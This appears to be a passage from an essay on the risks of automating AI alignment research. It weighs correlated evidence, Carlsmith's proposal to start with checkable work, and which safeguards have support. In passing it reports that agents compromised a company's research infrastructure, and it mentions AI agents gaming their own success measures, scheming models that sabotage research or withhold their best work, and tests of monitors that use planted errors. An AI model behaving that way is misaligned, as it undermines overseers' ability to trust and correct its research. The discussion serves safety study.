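An eleventh test that also missed 20% of the time, but did not depend on the same assumption, would reduce the risk from 5% to about 1% (0.05 × 0.2). Ninety more tests of the old kind would leave it near 5%.

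Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Agents built from one model also share training data and habits, which makes their papers more dependent on each other, and a large number of papers makes these dependencies harder to trace. Some appear only in larger groups of papers, so comparing two at a time won't find them. Others appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every earlier result that had ruled this out would become doubtful at once.

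Lenders made this kind of mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, according to a reader who commented on an online summary of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. Analysts had estimated how often loans would fail together using data from a period in which house prices had only risen. Testing the estimates on held-out data would not have helped, because that data came from the same period.

Another commenter expects people to allow for this by trusting AI research less. Readers would know that some of the work was bad but not which parts, so they might give millions of AI-written papers the weight they would give thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence. People probably will discount AI research, but counting fewer results does not correct for a mistake that the results share. Someone who counted the ten tests in the example as five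 would still calculate a risk of about one in 3,000 (0.2⁵), far below 5%.

### The case for starting with what people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he aims for AI systems that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Such systems should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and they could do much of the remaining work. People could still supervise them and step in when they saw a problem.

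His argument depends on how people judge different kinds of research:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a score improved | Making a model less sycophantic |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether training a model on insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Working out which threats future models could pose |

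People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, and that researchers have unusually good conditions for it. They can examine a model's behaviour and its internals, change either, and repeat the experiment as fast as their computers can run it. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a neuroscientist has only limited access to a living brain.

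He would therefore automate experimental research first and use it to develop better ways of judging the rest. One experiment he proposes uses recent string theory results that an AI model has not seen. Physicists from other fields, who could not evaluate the results directly, would try to reach the right answers with the model's help. They might have two copies of the model debate each claim, or break a long argument into parts. Since specialists already know the answers, the researchers could measure which method helped. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, or train a model on easier problems and test it on harder ones, using only problems that people can check. Automated researchers could run many of these experiments and suggest new ones.

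This plan isn't circular, because people don't have to solve the conceptual problems before automating work on them, just as they don't have to do new physics to build an AI that can do physics. At first, the AI only needs to match the best human researchers, so people would not immediately have to judge superhuman work. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems in biology, product design and AI development.

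Carlsmith acknowledges that this could fail if progress in other fields comes too late to help alignment, or if scheming models sabotage research or withhold their best work. There might also not be enough time, so he wants companies to be able to slow down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown.

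He and Bowkis's team disagree mainly about whether success on questions with known answers will carry over to questions without them. An agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests may become good at judging honesty, but if the tests measure honesty badly, it will also learn their faults. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm the transfer directly, because that would require already being able to judge the harder task. The results from Wen and colleagues' agents give some reason for caution, because only one of the two methods they transferred worked on both new datasets.

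Yet the two sides recommend similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also want to test non-experts on problems that experts can judge, and to give agents the records of finished research projects whose outcomes the agents have not seen. Neither paper reports results from such tests. The test with project records would be especially relevant to agenda choice. Researchers could show agents and people a project's records up to the point where the original team chose a direction, ask them what to do next, and compare their answers with what happened. This comparison would not show how the rejected directions would have turned out.

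### Where the laboratory comparison holds and breaks down

As at the A-Lab, researchers are less likely to correct a false success in a safety assessment than a false alarm. They will investigate a reported danger and may find that it does not exist, but if the assessment misses a real danger, the company goes ahead.

A false success could do more harm in alignment research than in materials science. Anyone who doubts a reported material can make it again, measure it with a better instrument and correct the record. The A-Lab's correction took almost 26 months, and the material did no harm in the meantime. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 in about 15 months. At that pace, a company could build several models on a mistaken safety judgement if the correction took as long as the A-Lab's.

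Unlike the powders in a chemistry lab, AI agents can also interfere with the research equipment. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The company could still stop and add restrictions, so a safety failure can be reversible, at least when someone notices it.

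In some ways, alignment researchers are better placed than chemists. Anyone with the same small model and code can cheaply repeat an experiment like those in Anthropic's August study, without ageing chemicals, leaking seals or contaminated plates affecting the result. This makes ordinary errors easier to find, and would have helped nearly all the physical laboratories in the earlier cases.

The difficulty is that the easy experiments and the important judgements concern different models. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note originally written for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off between safe feedback and direct feedback. In medicine, testing a drug in a dish is safe but may not predict its effect on patients, while giving it to patients is informative but could kill them. Developers who want more capable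 AI have safe options whether the feedback is indirect, as with benchmarks, or direct, as with sales. In alignment, the most direct test would be to release a possibly dangerous superintelligence and see what it did.

Whether the comparison with autonomous laboratories is useful depends on the decision. Choosing which of five training methods to try on a small model is much like choosing the next catalyst to test, and researchers can recover from a bad choice in an afternoon. Deciding that a line of research has covered the important dangers is closer to approving a drug without a trial in patients.

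Correction can work well when people can check the output, as in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a set of AI-generated results. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI. The company also revised 14 others that day. One mistake had spread to several papers, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, but it lasted about a day. This supports Carlsmith's proposal to begin with checkable work, but it is little evidence about research where errors are harder to identify.

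### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Held-out tests have the most direct support, because in Anthropic's experiments they exposed methods that worked only on the data used to develop them. But a method can pass one such test and fail others, as happened with prompt injection in August, and agents with unlimited submissions end up practicing on the hidden test. A held-out test therefore needs to be a different kind of test from those the agents work on, and the agents should get few chances to learn from it. The calculation with ten tests also supports using a different kind of test, since one different test was more useful than ninety similar ones.

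There is also reasonable support for having someone other than the agent set the measure. In Meta's undirected run and in most of Fei and colleagues' logs, agents settled on measures that were too easy. This safeguard stops an agent from making its own measure easier, but the measure may still be flawed. People set the A-Lab's threshold and its program's reward, and both let errors through. Agents can still help, as Arcadia Impact's did when they built harder tests, provided that someone else decides whether to adopt them. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice to decide this because it may miss the same problems as the first.

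An engineer commenting on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues proposes borrowing a method from the testing of vehicles and other physical systems. Testers list the situations that matter, measure how many the tests have covered, and search for situations missing from the list. This would put a number on part of a vague judgement and could reveal neglected areas. The engineer concedes that it would not show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment or solve the problem of correlated evidence.

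The best evidence for the value of independent replication comes from biology. When Roper and colleagues used a robot to test published claims, only about half as many held up across teams or conditions as passed the easier check of repeatability. Outsiders also found the A-Lab's errors after its own routine checks had missed them. Alignment teams could repeat experiments on small models with little compute, but if nine copies of Claude agreed, that would be closer to one independent result than to nine. Using another company's model should help somewhat, and a human team using a different measure would be more independent still. Outsiders also need access. The evaluator METR recently assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

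Writing down methods before seeing results has weaker support. It should prevent agents from running many random seeds and reporting the best, or from looking for faults only in unwelcome results. The Chalmers team's fixed rule for excluding bad wells and the watermarking study's scoring rule both applied this principle. But neither team compared its rule with having none, and no study described here has tested whether written plans make research agents more reliable. Another of the commenters has built a prototype in which each agent works to a "contract" that states its hypothesis and expected output. The contract comes with a script for repeating the work and a list of shared assumptions and datasets, so a fault in one dataset immediately casts doubt on every result that used it. The commenter had not yet found the prototype better than their usual way of working with agents.

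Reserving effort for neglected directions has the least direct evidence, although it addresses agenda choice most closely. Anthropic's two experiments gave conflicting results on assigned directions, and neither required agents to stay with an unpopular direction. Some of the reserved effort would also have to support people who build tests for failures that don't yet have any.

Someone must also decide which directions count as neglected, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people do this well. A team could allocate part of the reserve by lottery among ideas that pass a basic check. Jia and colleagues used random choice to show that chemists had been avoiding ingredients that worked about as well as the popular ones. It is unknown whether a lottery would expose similar habits in the choice of research directions, and trying each idea drawn would cost far more than running a chemistry experiment.

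Teams could also measure how well their reviews work. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one group instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another group, with its own agents, tries to find them. Li and colleagues tested monitors in a similar way, using cheating in agents' logs. A funding body could use a comparable score for spotting flawed research conclusions to judge how much to trust a favourable review, at least for the kinds of error the test included.
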